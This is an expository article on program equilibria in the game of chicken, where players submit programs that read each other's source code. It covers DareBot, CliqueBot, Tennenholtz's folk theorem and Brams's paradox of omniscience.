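# Program Equilibria in the Game of Chicken: What Happens When the Players Are Programs That Read Each Other's Code

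## The game of chicken and the rules for submitting programs

Chicken is a game for two players in which each wants the other to back down and both do worst if neither does. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers drive straight at each other. A driver who swerves while the other keeps going is the "chicken", and if neither swerves, both may die. Economists and political scientists use the game as a model of standoffs, and Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to it. Biologists call the game hawk-dove and use it to study animals that compete for a resource.

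In a program game, each of the two players writes a computer program to play in their place, and each program can read the other's source code before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. Most of the literature on program equilibrium deals with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a closely related game, and shows that programs can sustain cooperation between players who meet only once. Chicken needs its own treatment because the harshest threat a program can make is a crash that hurts both sides.

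### The payoffs

Each player can either dare (keep going) or swerve. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column swerves | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row dares** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The order of the payoffs, 4 > 3 > 1 > 0, matters more than their exact sizes. Daring earns more than swerving against an opponent who swerves (4 rather than 3), but less against an opponent who dares (0 rather than 1). The best move is thus the opposite of the opponent's move, and any two-player game with payoffs in this order is a game of chicken. Below, "yield" means to swerve while the other player dares, which earns 1. When both players swerve, each earns 3 and neither has yielded.

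Swapping the two lowest payoffs in chicken, so that a crash gives each player 1 and swerving against a darer gives 0, turns the game into the Prisoner's Dilemma. Daring is then better against both a swerver (4 rather than 3) and a darer (1 rather than 0). A player who reasons this way will dare whatever the other does, and two such players get 1 each when they could have had 3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, swerving is called "cooperating" and daring is called "defecting". *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines the game by the order T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating with a defector. In chicken, the order is T > R > S > P.

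One cannot carry results between the Prisoner's Dilemma and chicken simply by renaming the moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that cannot work out what its opponent will do can safely defect, since that is the better reply either way. Chicken has no such default. Daring when in doubt risks a crash, and swerving when in doubt concedes 4 to any opponent that can make the program doubt.

Hawk-dove fits the same pattern. Two animals contest a resource of value V. A hawk is ready to fight for it, while a dove only makes a display. A hawk that meets a dove gets V and the dove gets 0, and two doves get V/2 each. Two hawks fight until one suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. If hawk corresponds to dare and dove to swerve, the payoffs have the same order as in chicken whenever C exceeds V: V > V/2 > 0 > (V − C)/2. For example, V = 4 and C = 8 give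 payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −2. If C is less than V, (V − C)/2 rises above 0, the two lowest payoffs change places, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The hawk-dove payoffs match those in the table above only in their order. In hawk-dove, two doves share V, and a hawk facing a dove takes all of V, so the total is the same in both cases. In the table, the total is 6 when both players swerve and 5 when only one does, so their combined payoff is lower in the lopsided outcome. Results that depend only on the order of the payoffs hold for both versions, but claims about averages or totals need checking against the particular numbers.

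### Chicken without programs

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Chicken has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. In one, Row dares and Column swerves. Row gets 4 and would get 3 by swerving, while Column gets 1 and would get 0 by daring. In the other, the roles are reversed. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by daring. A crash, where both dare, is not one either, because either player could go from 0 to 1 by swerving.

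In the third equilibrium, both players randomise. Suppose the opponent dares with probability q. Daring earns 4 when the opponent swerves and nothing otherwise, so it earns 4(1 − q) on average. Swerving earns 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q. A player is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, and 4 − 4q = 3 − 2q gives q = 1/2, so each player dares half the time. All four cells of the table come up equally often, so the players crash in a quarter of all games and each earns (3 + 1 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2 on average. This is the only equilibrium that treats the players alike, but both would do better if both swerved, since each would then earn 3.

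An outside signal can improve on it, though not enough to give each player 3. Suppose a referee picks one of three instructions with equal probability: both swerve, only Row dares, or only Column dares. The referee tells each player only their own move. A player told to dare knows that the other will swerve, so obeying is best. A player told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to dare or to swerve, so swerving is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and daring is worth (4 + 0)/2 = 2, and disobeying gains nothing. Each player then averages (3 + 4 + 1)/3, about 2.67, and they never crash. The referee cannot raise this average, because if mutual swerving came up any more often, a player told to swerve would do better to dare. Self-interested players therefore cannot be certain of getting 3 each, with or without a referee of this kind.

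Later results depend on the minimax value of the ordinary game, which is the highest payoff a player can secure when the opponent tries to minimize it. In chicken this value is 1. If the opponent dares with probability q, the player can earn 4(1 − q) by daring or 3 − 2q by swerving. Both fall as q rises, so the opponent minimizes the player's best payoff by always daring, which leaves the player 0 for daring and 1 for swerving. The player can also guarantee at least 1 by always swerving, and any chance of daring lowers that guarantee because the opponent might dare too.

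The punishment that enforces the minimax value is therefore to dare, without randomising. If the victim gives way, the punisher gets 4, the best payoff in the table. If the victim dares too, both get 0, the worst. The Prisoner's Dilemma swaps the two lowest payoffs, so a punisher there runs no such risk. Defecting also holds the victim to 1, but the punisher always gets at least 1 too.

### The program game

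Now let the players submit programs. The game runs as follows.

1. Both authors know the payoff table and the set of programs from which they may choose.
2. Each author chooses a program without knowing which one the other is choosing.
3. A computer gives each program the source code of the other and runs both.
4. Each program produces a move, and the authors receive the payoffs in the table.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) puts steps 3 and 4 into a single line of code. The outcome of a game between two agents is a pair of moves, the one agent 1 returns when given agent 2's source code and the one agent 2 returns when given agent 1's source code. Neither program receives the other's move as input, only the source code that will determine it.

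In step 2, the authors choose their programs at the same time, as the drivers do in the ordinary game, without seeing each other's code. The programs read each other's code only after neither author can revise. If one author could inspect the opponent's finished program before writing a reply, they would be playing a different game, in which the opponent moves first. Here, each author has to decide in advance how their program will respond to every program it might meet, including those the other author never writes.

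The rules must also cover programs that run forever, because they produce no move and so have no entry in the payoff table. In *Program Equilibrium*, the 2004 paper that gave the subject its name, Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops, so every program stops. He notes that a richer language would need a rule requiring each program to reach a decision whatever the other programs are. He also penalizes invalid programs by giving the player who submits one a payoff below anything in the original game and everyone else a payoff above anything in it. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead limits the running time or the number of steps. Duclaux and colleagues put the condition on the whole set of admissible programs, which they call "mutually halting" if every program in it stops and produces a move against every other. Putting the condition on the set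 helps because two programs may each finish promptly against simple opponents but run forever against each other, so one cannot always establish that a program is safe by examining it alone.

With the outcome fixed for every pair of programs, the program game is an ordinary game in which the strategies happen to be programs. Write U₁(p, q) for what the first author earns when the first author submits p and the second submits q, and U₂(p, q) for what the second earns. A pair (p\*, q\*) is a program equilibrium if

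- U₁(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₁(p, q\*) for every admissible program p, and
- U₂(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₂(p\*, q) for every admissible program q.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so an author may have other programs that would do equally well. Because the programs read each other's code, one author's change of program can change the other side's move. In ordinary chicken, a player who abandons mutual swerving can count on the opponent still swerving, and so gets a payoff of 4. In the program game, the opponent's program stays the same but reads different code, and may respond with a different move. Whether abandoning mutual swerving still benefits an author therefore depends on the opponent's program.

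### Where the idea came from

Howard wanted to make sense of an argument that the game theorist Anatol Rapoport made in the 1960s. Rapoport argued that two perfectly rational players in the same position must reason in the same way, so each should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, knowing that the other will too. Howard assumed that the players know each other's algorithms, rather than that they know each other to be rational. He credited the idea to Ken Binmore, who had proposed studying players who wear their Gödel numbers (numerical encodings of their programs) on their foreheads.

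Howard's main example is a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. It was not obvious that such a program could exist, since it seems to need a complete copy of its own text inside itself, but Howard showed that it could by printing one in BASIC. He then imagined a tournament between five copies of this program and five programs that always defect, with a payoff of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. Each copy of the self-recognising program finishes with 13 points and each defector with 9. According to a note at the end of the paper, R. P. McAfee had found the same result independently in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*.

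Ariel Rubinstein took up this setting in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, in an exercise about two drivers approaching a narrow bridge, a common illustration of chicken. In 2004, Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium", defined it generally, and proved a theorem about which payoffs such equilibria can reach in any game. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His practical example was the software that bids for users in eBay auctions. Critch and colleagues, who call the field open-source game theory, also consider institutions, such as a company that can read another company's bylaws. Duclaux and colleagues add that the weights of AI models could serve as programs too.

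### What a program can do with the code it reads

A program can compare its opponent's text with some other text, usually its own, as Howard's does. It can also look for a proof about the opponent. The programs that Critch and colleagues study go through every string of characters up to a fixed length, check whether any of them is a valid proof that the opponent will make a particular move, and choose their own move based on the result. Or a program can run the opponent's code. Howard noted that if the opponent does the same, each waits for the other and neither finishes. Proving and running are not entirely separate methods, because a completed simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does, as Duclaux and colleagues point out.

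A program may also ignore the other program's code. DareBot always dares and SwerveBot always swerves. They are the chicken versions of what Critch and colleagues call DefectBot and CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues assume that both authors can always submit constant programs like these, which seems reasonable because they are the simplest programs to write.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises is still an equilibrium when the players submit the matching constant programs. In chicken, if one player submits DareBot and the other SwerveBot, the first earns 4 and cannot do better, while the second faces an opponent that will always dare and can get at most 1. Two SwerveBots are not in equilibrium, because either player could switch to DareBot and earn 4 against an opponent that ignores the new code.

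## One program written to dare, and the responsive programs that yield to it

DareBot forms a program equilibrium with any program q that swerves when it reads DareBot's code, however q reaches that decision. The argument is the same as for SwerveBot, and the payoffs are again 4 for DareBot and 1 for q.

Very different programs can serve as q. One compares the opponent's text with DareBot's, swerves if the two match and dares otherwise. Another is a responsive program, which tries only to make the best reply to its opponent's move. The best reply to a dare is to swerve, so a responsive program that recognises that DareBot will dare will swerve. The yielding author earns 1 in each case, and the equilibrium gives no reason to prefer one of these programs to another. Their results differ only against programs other than DareBot. Against SwerveBot, for example, a second SwerveBot earns 3, while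 a responsive program that can predict SwerveBot's move dares and earns 4.

The game also provides no basis for deciding which author should submit DareBot. The payoffs are symmetric, so every equilibrium in which the first author gets 4 and the second gets 1 has a counterpart with those payoffs swapped. If each author expects to be the one who dares, both submit DareBot and the programs crash. *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis* (Brams, 2001) mentions a driver who rips off the steering wheel in full view of the other driver and so can no longer swerve. Submitting DareBot is a similar commitment, but its author has to make it before seeing whether the other author has done the same.

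These lopsided equilibria do not depend on how much the programs can read. Duclaux and colleagues extend their theorem on constant programs, which covers DareBot paired with SwerveBot, to programs that may have only partial information about their opponents. Instead of source code, each program receives a belief, which is a probability distribution over the programs that the opponent's author may have submitted. The belief may identify the opponent exactly, narrow the possibilities or reveal nothing. In every case, a pair of constant programs is an equilibrium exactly when their moves are an equilibrium of the original game. DareBot paired with SwerveBot is therefore an equilibrium at every level of transparency, and a pair of SwerveBots is not an equilibrium at any level.

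Reading can add equilibria to chicken, but it cannot remove these two. It adds none if each author can always change what their program does without changing what the other program observes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, leaving aside equilibria in which somebody randomises, program equilibria then have exactly the same outcomes as the equilibria of the original game, so in chicken one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. When information is poor, a responsive program is a riskier partner for DareBot than SwerveBot is, since it may dare because it fails to recognise DareBot.

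### Why a responsive program earns 1 in every equilibrium

DareBot's author earns 4 from a responsive program, and a responsive program cannot do better in an equilibrium with any other opponent than it does against DareBot. To prove this, suppose that (p, q) is a program equilibrium and that q swerves against DareBot.

1. The author of p could submit DareBot instead and earn 4.
2. In an equilibrium this switch brings no gain, so the author of p already earns 4, the most the table allows.
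3. An author earns 4 only by daring against an opponent that swerves, so the author of q earns 1.

The proof uses only one fact about q, its move against DareBot. So q may search for proofs, run its opponent's code or compare texts, with any amount of computing power. The payoffs need only be ordered as in a game of chicken, and the author of q then gets the second-lowest payoff, whatever its size. The rules must also allow DareBot.

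Two responsive programs that recognise DareBot and swerve are therefore never in equilibrium with each other. Either author could switch to DareBot and earn 4, so both would have to earn 4 in equilibrium, and no cell of the table pays 4 to both. If the two programs swerve against each other, for example, each author earns 3 and would gain by switching. So in every equilibrium, at least one program dares against DareBot.

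This result describes equilibria and does not predict what a responsive program will earn in a particular game. The opposing author may have submitted SwerveBot out of caution, or a second responsive program, and the first program would then earn 4 or perhaps 3. But if the opposing author learned they were facing a responsive program, they would want to replace either of these with DareBot.

If q swerves against DareBot with probability s, DareBot earns 4s on average, so the opposing author must earn at least that much in any equilibrium. Above an average of 3, each extra point for one author lowers the most the other can average by 2, because an author can average more than 3 only if play sometimes ends in the lopsided outcome (4, 1) instead of mutual swerving (3, 3). If a program swerves against DareBot nine times in ten, the opposing author must therefore earn at least 3.6 in equilibrium,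 which leaves the program's own author at most 3 − 2 × 0.6 = 1.8. Both authors can average 3 in equilibrium only if neither program swerves against DareBot more than three times in four. The same limits apply to an author who picks at random among several programs, with s as the overall chance that the chosen program swerves.

This result has no counterpart in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A responsive program in that game does best against an unconditional defector by defecting, which also denies its opponent the top payoff. In chicken, a responsive program does best against DareBot by yielding, which gives DareBot the top payoff of 4.

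### The same game between the authors

A responsive program that does not randomise cannot play a best reply to its own copy, because the two must make the same move and the best reply in chicken is always the opposite of the opponent's move. The outcome depends on what the program does when it fails to find a best reply. CautiousBot, which dares only if it proves that the opponent swerves, swerves against its copy. BoldBot, which swerves only if it proves that the opponent dares, crashes into its copy.

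*Modal Chicken*, an informal online post, analyzes CarefulBot, a program that behaves like CautiousBot. CarefulBot is based on the rule "I swerve if and only if my opponent doesn't swerve." It dares against SwerveBot and swerves against DareBot, which the post calls NerveBot. Against a copy of itself it swerves, even though the copy also swerves and daring would have earned more.

Suppose now that each author chooses between DareBot and CarefulBot. The payoffs to the authors are as follows.

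| | Column submits CarefulBot | Column submits DareBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Row submits CarefulBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row submits DareBot** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This table has the same payoffs as the original game of chicken, with "submit DareBot" in place of "dare" and "submit CarefulBot" in place of "swerve". The programmers have delegated the game to programs that read each other's code, but they now face the same game when they choose which program to submit. As in the ordinary game, either one submits DareBot and the other submits CarefulBot, or each chooses between the two programs by coin toss and averages 2.

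CarefulBot's ability to read has no effect in this table. SwerveBot would produce the same four cells, since it also swerves against DareBot and against a copy of itself. Reading helps only if some author might submit a program like SwerveBot, and no author choosing among these three programs has a reason to. SwerveBot earns 1 against DareBot, as CarefulBot does, but it earns 3 against SwerveBot where CarefulBot would earn 4, and 1 against CarefulBot where CarefulBot would earn 3. An author who rules out SwerveBot is again choosing between CarefulBot and DareBot.

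A more sophisticated program also yields to the program written to dare. *Modal Chicken* describes AstuteBot, which dares if it can prove that its opponent would be able to prove that AstuteBot dares and would then swerve. Otherwise, AstuteBot swerves. The post presents its results tentatively, but if they are right, the three programs earn the following payoffs, with the row author's first.

| | DareBot | CarefulBot | AstuteBot |
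|---|---|---|---|
| **DareBot** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **CarefulBot** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **AstuteBot** | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

AstuteBot earns 4 against CarefulBot and 3 against its own copy, and it does no worse than CarefulBot against DareBot. It breaks the equilibrium in which both authors toss a coin between DareBot and CarefulBot. Against such an opponent, AstuteBot averages (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, while DareBot and CarefulBot average 2 each. So no author has a reason to submit CarefulBot once AstuteBot is available. With CarefulBot gone, the remaining payoffs are again those of chicken. However many cleverer programs are added in this way, each one that swerves against DareBot still earns 1 in equilibrium against it.

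The authors fare worse if the only alternative to DareBot is a program that crashes into its own copy, as BoldBot does. If both submit BoldBot, each gets 0 instead of 3. There are still two lopsided equilibria, in which one author submits DareBot and the other submits BoldBot. In the equilibrium where both authors randomize, an author who meets DareBot with probability q gets an average of 4(1 − q) by submitting DareBot and q by submitting BoldBot. These are equal at q = 4/5, where each author averages 0.8.

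### The paradox of omniscience

Steven Brams, a political scientist at New York University, found the weakness of the responsive player before anyone had written about program equilibrium. In *Superior Beings* (2007; first edition 1983), Brams asks how a being with powers such as omniscience would fare in games against an ordinary player. Foresight can hurt a player in chicken, though one would expect it to help in most games. Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience.

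Suppose an omniscient player always foresees an ordinary player's move, and the ordinary player knows this. If the ordinary player dares, the omniscient player must choose between swerving for 1 and crashing for 0. An omniscient player who wants the higher payoff will swerve, so the ordinary player dares and gets 4. A commenter on the online post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the popular version: "if you play Chicken with God, then God loses."

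Foresight hurts the omniscient player here because the ordinary player knows about it. If the ordinary player didn't know and dared half the time, the omniscient player would dare when the other was about to swerve and swerve when the other was about to dare. That would never lead to a crash and would earn (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 on average, against 2 for a player without foresight. Once the ordinary player learns of the foresight and exploits it, the omniscient player's payoff falls to 1. Brams notes that one may see the loss as what the player gives up for information that has value of its own.

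In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, the book's fourth chapter, Brams checks how common the problem is by going through all 78 games in which two players have two moves each and can rank the four outcomes from best to worst without ties. *Theory of Moves*, a textbook chapter on Brams's later theory, explains that this count treats two games as one if swapping the players or relabelling their moves turns one into the other. Six of the games, including Chicken, are fully open to the paradox, meaning that the ordinary player gets their best outcome and the omniscient player does not get theirs.

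Each of the six games has two equilibria without randomising, one best for the first player and the other best for the second. Chicken is the most dangerous case, but the pattern also occurs where there is little danger. For example, two friends may want to meet, but one prefers the café and the other the park. If the first can foresee where the second will go, and the second knows this, the second goes to the park and waits.

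In two further games the ordinary player still does better than the omniscient one but gets only a second-best outcome. Both players would prefer the result that gives the ordinary player their best outcome and the omniscient player their second-best. To reach it, the ordinary player would have to make a move that the omniscient player would foresee and exploit, switching to a reply that is even better for the omniscient player and worse for the ordinary one. The ordinary player therefore makes the safer move, and the omniscient player's foresight leaves both worse off.

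### Brams's way out, and a reply

Brams proposes to resolve the paradox by changing the rules. In his "theory of moves", the players' first choices only set a starting point. Either player may then switch to their other move, the opponent may respond by switching too, and they alternate until the player whose turn it is prefers to stop. Only the final outcome determines the payoffs. The players look ahead through the whole sequence before leaving the starting point, and if one gains by leaving while the other would rather stay, the one who wants to leave prevails.

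Under these rules mutual swerving becomes stable. If Row dared instead, Column could respond by daring too, which would lead to the crash. Row would then swerve to get 1 instead of 0, and Column, now with 4, would stop. Row therefore does better to stay at 3. The same reasoning applies to Column, and Brams calls an outcome that survives this kind of forward thinking a "nonmyopic equilibrium".

The lopsided outcomes reverse when play starts from them. If Row dares and Column swerves at the start, Column can dare in turn, and Row then has to swerve to avoid the crash. These are the final payoffs from all four starting points.

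| | Column starts by swerving | Column starts by daring |
|---|---|---|
| **Row starts by swerving** | 3, 3 | 4, 1 |
| **Row starts by daring** | 1, 4 | 1, 4 or 4, 1 |

In the bottom right cell, whoever backs away first gets 1. Row never does better by starting with a dare. If Column swerves, Row earns 1 by daring but would have earned 3 by swerving. If Column dares, Row earns at most 4 by daring and would have been sure of 4 by swerving. The same is true for Column. An ordinary player who knows that the opponent can foresee the first move therefore gains nothing by daring, and both end up with 3.

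This works only if the players can pass through the crash unharmed and if a player who has dared can still change course. Brams defends such rules with the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States imposed a blockade, kept an air strike in reserve and waited for the Soviet response. Neither side's first move was final, and he argues that in many conflicts the payoff depends overwhelmingly on where the parties end up. The argument has some force for a crisis that unfolds over thirteen days, but it does not help players who each submit one program that makes one move. If both programs dare, both players get 0 and have no later turn in which to back away.

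Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, rejects the resolution on similar grounds, arguing that the paradox has no resolution in normal games. If "normal" means normal form, in which the players choose once and a table gives the payoffs, Jordan and Brams need not disagree about chicken itself. Brams shows that the paradox disappears in a different game, with countermoves, while Jordan holds that it remains in the original. Jordan adds that omniscience is not the only divine attribute that can be a liability in such games. Brams does not claim that countermoves always help, and his chapter also describes a second paradox of omniscience, affecting six games, that they may fail to resolve.

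### Foresight on one side and on both

Like Brams's omniscient player, a responsive program that meets DareBot adjusts to a fixed move. The ordinary player in Brams's game, however, knows that the opponent will see the move and choose the reply with the highest payoff. DareBot's author knows only that the other program will receive DareBot's code, but the program may ignore it, as a second DareBot would.

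The roles are also settled in advance in Brams's game. One player has foresight, and the player without it dares. When two programs read each other, either author can submit the fixed program or the one that adjusts. By the paradox's reasoning, each should submit the fixed program, but if both do, they each get 0.

If neither program is fixed and each looks for the best reply to the other, neither has a settled move to predict, because each one's move depends on the other's. Both outcomes in which one program dares and the other yields would be consistent, but the payoff table gives no reason to choose one over the other, and two identical programs can reach neither.

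Some forms of foresight do help a player. *Modal Chicken* compares AstuteBot's encounter with CarefulBot to "Agent-Simulates-Predictor" problems, in which an agent can work out what the party trying to predict it will conclude. AstuteBot gains because it understands how CarefulBot will react to AstuteBot's own code. The ordinary player in Brams's game wins through the same kind of knowledge. The omniscient player knows which move is coming, but this is of little use because the ordinary player has already counted on the reply.

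Seeing that an opponent will dare does not force a player to swerve. Brams's omniscient player loses because it always takes the better of two bad payoffs, 1 instead of 0. An author can instead write a program that predicts from DareBot's code that DareBot will dare, and dares anyway.

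## Mutual swerving held in place by the threat of a crash

CliqueBot dares when it reads DareBot's code, and it does so without predicting anything. It compares the opponent's code with its own, character by character:

- if the two texts are identical, swerve;
- otherwise, dare.

CliqueBot is Howard's self-recognising program with the Prisoner's Dilemma moves replaced by those of chicken. When two copies play each other, each detects the match and swerves, and each author earns 3.

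To check that this is a program equilibrium, suppose the first author submits CliqueBot and the second submits a different program. CliqueBot dares because the two programs' texts differ, which leaves three cases to consider.

1. If the new program swerves against CliqueBot, the second author yields and earns 1.
2. If it dares, the programs crash and the second author earns 0.
3. If it randomises, the second author averages something between 0 and 1.

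Submitting CliqueBot earns 3, so switching to any other program lowers the second author's payoff by at least 2, and the same holds for the first author. This is true even if the new program predicts CliqueBot's move perfectly, because its text still differs from CliqueBot's.

The table shows how CliqueBot fares alongside the two programs that ignore what they read.

| | CliqueBot | DareBot | SwerveBot |
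|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **DareBot** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **SwerveBot** | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If neither player randomises, this table has three equilibria: both players submit CliqueBot, or one submits DareBot and the other SwerveBot, in either order. CliqueBot paired with SwerveBot is not an equilibrium, because the player using SwerveBot could switch to CliqueBot and earn 3 instead of 1.

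CliqueBot earns at least as much as DareBot against each of the three programs here, and more against a copy of itself. But against a program that swerves when it reads DareBot's exact text and dares otherwise, DareBot earns 4 and CliqueBot crashes.

Duclaux and colleagues make the same check for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where CliqueBot defects if the other author switches programs, so that author gets at most the payoff for mutual defection. *Math for AI safety*, a 2026 survey for mathematicians, calls CliqueBot unexploitable in that game because it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. In chicken, CliqueBot likewise never swerves against an opponent that dares, since it swerves only against a copy of itself, but its author can still get the worst payoff in the table. Against DareBot, CliqueBot crashes and earns 0, while SwerveBot would have earned 1.

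CliqueBot needs its own text for the comparison. Howard showed that a programmer can build that text into the program. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) uses the term "quines" for programs that reproduce their own source code. Building in the text is unnecessary in Tennenholtz's language, because each program can refer to itself as a file.

### A threat with no second decision

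A driver may threaten to keep going unless the other swerves. If the other keeps going, the first driver earns 0 by carrying out the threat and 1 by backing down. The other driver can foresee this, so they may not believe the threat.

CliqueBot's author can choose between crashing (payoff 0) and yielding (payoff 1) only while writing the program. The program itself does not compare the two. It dares whenever its opponent's text differs from its own. The author may regret this when the opponent turns out to be DareBot, but can no longer revise the program. If both authors submit CliqueBot, neither program carries out the threat to dare.

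In *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Bastianello and Ismail trace the idea back at least to Thomas Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining, where he wrote that a player "must commit himself to a conditional choice". DareBot commits its author to one move whatever happens. CliqueBot adds a promise to swerve against a copy of itself, which gives the other author a reason to submit the same program.

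People also make commitments of this kind without computers. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a shop that advertises a television for $500 and promises to match any competitor's price. A rival then has little to gain from a lower price, because the shop has committed to matching it. The paper also mentions a player who hands the game to an agent with irreversible instructions, which is close to what an author does by submitting a program.

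Players who meet repeatedly can also sustain cooperation by threatening to punish each other in later rounds. In repeated chicken, however, a player who dares against a swerver gets 4 before the punishment starts, so the threat works only if that player cares enough about future payoffs. A player who abandons CliqueBot never gets the 4, because the other player's CliqueBot reads the new code and dares in the same round.

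### The theorem on attainable payoffs

Tennenholtz extended this construction to every game with finitely many players and moves. He showed that program equilibria can produce a set of payoffs exactly when it is feasible and individually rational. A set of payoffs is *feasible* if the players can obtain it on average when each chooses a move independently, possibly at random, and *individually rational* if each player gets at least their minimax value. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after similar ones for repeated games.

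The proof constructs a single program that all the players submit. With two players, it works as follows.

1. The program stores a target, which is the move, or the probabilities of the moves, that each player should play.
2. It also stores a punishment for each player, which is the opponent's strategy that holds that player to the minimax value.
3. It compares the opponent's text with its own. If they differ, it plays the punishment against the opponent and stops.
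4. If they match, it plays its own player's part of the target.

For the last step, the program's move has to depend on which player it represents. In Tennenholtz's language, each program can look up its player's index, 1 or 2, so two identical programs can make different moves. The target can then be for player 1 to dare and player 2 to swerve, which earns them 4 and 1.

Suppose both authors submit this program. The texts match, so both programs play the target and each author earns the target payoff. If one author submits anything else, the other's program detects the difference and plays the punishment, so the author who switched earns at most the minimax value. The target payoff is at least that high, so neither author gains by switching.

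Tennenholtz's proof covers only this direction, but the other has a short proof in chicken. An author who earned less than 1 could switch to SwerveBot, which earns at least 1 against any program, so no equilibrium pays less than 1. Equilibrium payoffs are also feasible, because each program makes its own random draw after reading the other's code. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer state both directions explicitly in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), restricting the set of programs to avoid problems with programs that never stop.

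In chicken, the punishment is to dare and the minimax value is 1. With mutual swerving as the target, the program behaves just as CliqueBot does.

### Which outcomes the theorem admits and excludes

Suppose that Row's program dares with probability x against its copy, and Column's with probability y. Averaging over the four cells of the payoff table gives

- Row: 3 + x − 2y − 2xy
- Column: 3 + y − 2x − 2xy

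Any x and y that make both players' average payoffs at least 1 give an equilibrium. For example, if Column always swerves and Row dares half the time, Row averages 3.5 and Column averages 2. By changing how often Row dares, the players can reach any split between 3 each and 4 for Row with 1 for Column.

If both programs are certain to dare, each author gets 0, so this is never an equilibrium. If Row is certain to dare (x = 1), Column averages 1 − y, which is below 1 unless y = 0. A program that is certain to dare can therefore be in equilibrium only with one that is certain to swerve against it.

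Crashes can still be frequent. If both programs dare with the same probability x, each author averages 3 − x − 2x², which is at least 1 when x is at most (√17 − 1)/4, or about 0.781. At that limit, each author averages exactly 1, and the programs crash about 61% of the time (0.781²), only one swerves about 34% of the time, and both swerve about 5% of the time. This is the highest crash rate in any equilibrium of this kind, because crashes are less likely in those where the programs dare with different probabilities.

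In the ordinary game, two players who randomise crash a quarter of the time and average 2. So programs that read each other's code can have equilibria that are worse for both authors than any symmetric equilibrium of the ordinary game. The bad equilibrium is stable because each program always dares against any program whose text differs from its own. If one author switches to a more peaceful program that never dares at random, the other program is sure to dare, and the author who switched earns 1, which is no improvement.

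An author cannot write the limit of 0.781 into a program exactly, because it depends on √17, which has infinitely many decimals. Tennenholtz notes that computers store probabilities only to a finite precision. Rounding down to 0.78 gives each author a payoff slightly above 1, and the programs still form an equilibrium.

### Joint lotteries and the cost of computing

In Tennenholtz's theorem, each program randomises separately. Kalai and colleagues let the players randomise together, and illustrate the difference with two firms deciding whether to enter a market. A firm earns 10 if it enters alone, 1 if both enter, and nothing if it stays out. If the firms randomise separately with the same probability of entering, the most they can average is 25/9 each, or about 2.78, which they get by entering with probability 5/9. If they toss one coin to decide which of them enters, they average 5 each.

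To make this possible without an outside referee, each player submits a commitment device with three parts:

- a proposed probability distribution over the outcomes of the game;
- a number between 0 and 1;
- a fallback move.

If the two proposals are identical, the rules add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the remainder to select an outcome from the proposed distribution. If the proposals differ, both players make their fallback moves. In equilibrium, both players choose their numbers at random and use the punishment as the fallback. Neither player can bias the lottery, because the other's random number makes the remainder equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

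Kalai and colleagues point out that their devices are simpler than Tennenholtz's programs in one respect, because a device outputs a definite move rather than probabilities. Their devices can reach more payoffs because players may randomise when choosing a device, and the two devices can then use both players' random numbers. Tennenholtz considers only equilibria in which each player picks one definite program.

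With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a joint lottery adds no new payoffs to chicken. The best payoff pairs lie on the lines from (3, 3) to (4, 1) and from (3, 3) to (1, 4), and the programs' authors can already reach every point on them by having one program always swerve while the other randomises. A lottery does allow a different mix of outcomes. If it selects a crash two times in three and mutual swerving otherwise, each author averages 1, the same as without the lottery, but the crash rate rises from 61% to 67%.

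A shared coin toss makes more difference when the payoff from daring is higher. If daring against a swerver gave 7 instead of 4, tossing a coin to decide which program dares and which swerves would give each author an average of (7 + 1)/2 = 4. If the programs randomised separately, each daring with the same probability, they could average at most 3.2, by daring one time in five.

A joint lottery also differs from the referee who privately tells each player what to do. With the referee, the players could average at most 2.67, and disobeying does not change the other player's instruction. But as Kalai and colleagues explain, submitting a different device changes the other device's move, so both players can get 3.

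Neither theorem reduces the players' payoffs for time spent computing. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow added such a discount to the program game, and Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, extended this to games in which the players cannot read each other's programs. After t steps of computing, a payoff is multiplied by (1 − δ)^t, where δ is a small constant. They report that Fortnow's earlier version used a single discount rate for all players and that he used it to obtain a broader range of program equilibria.

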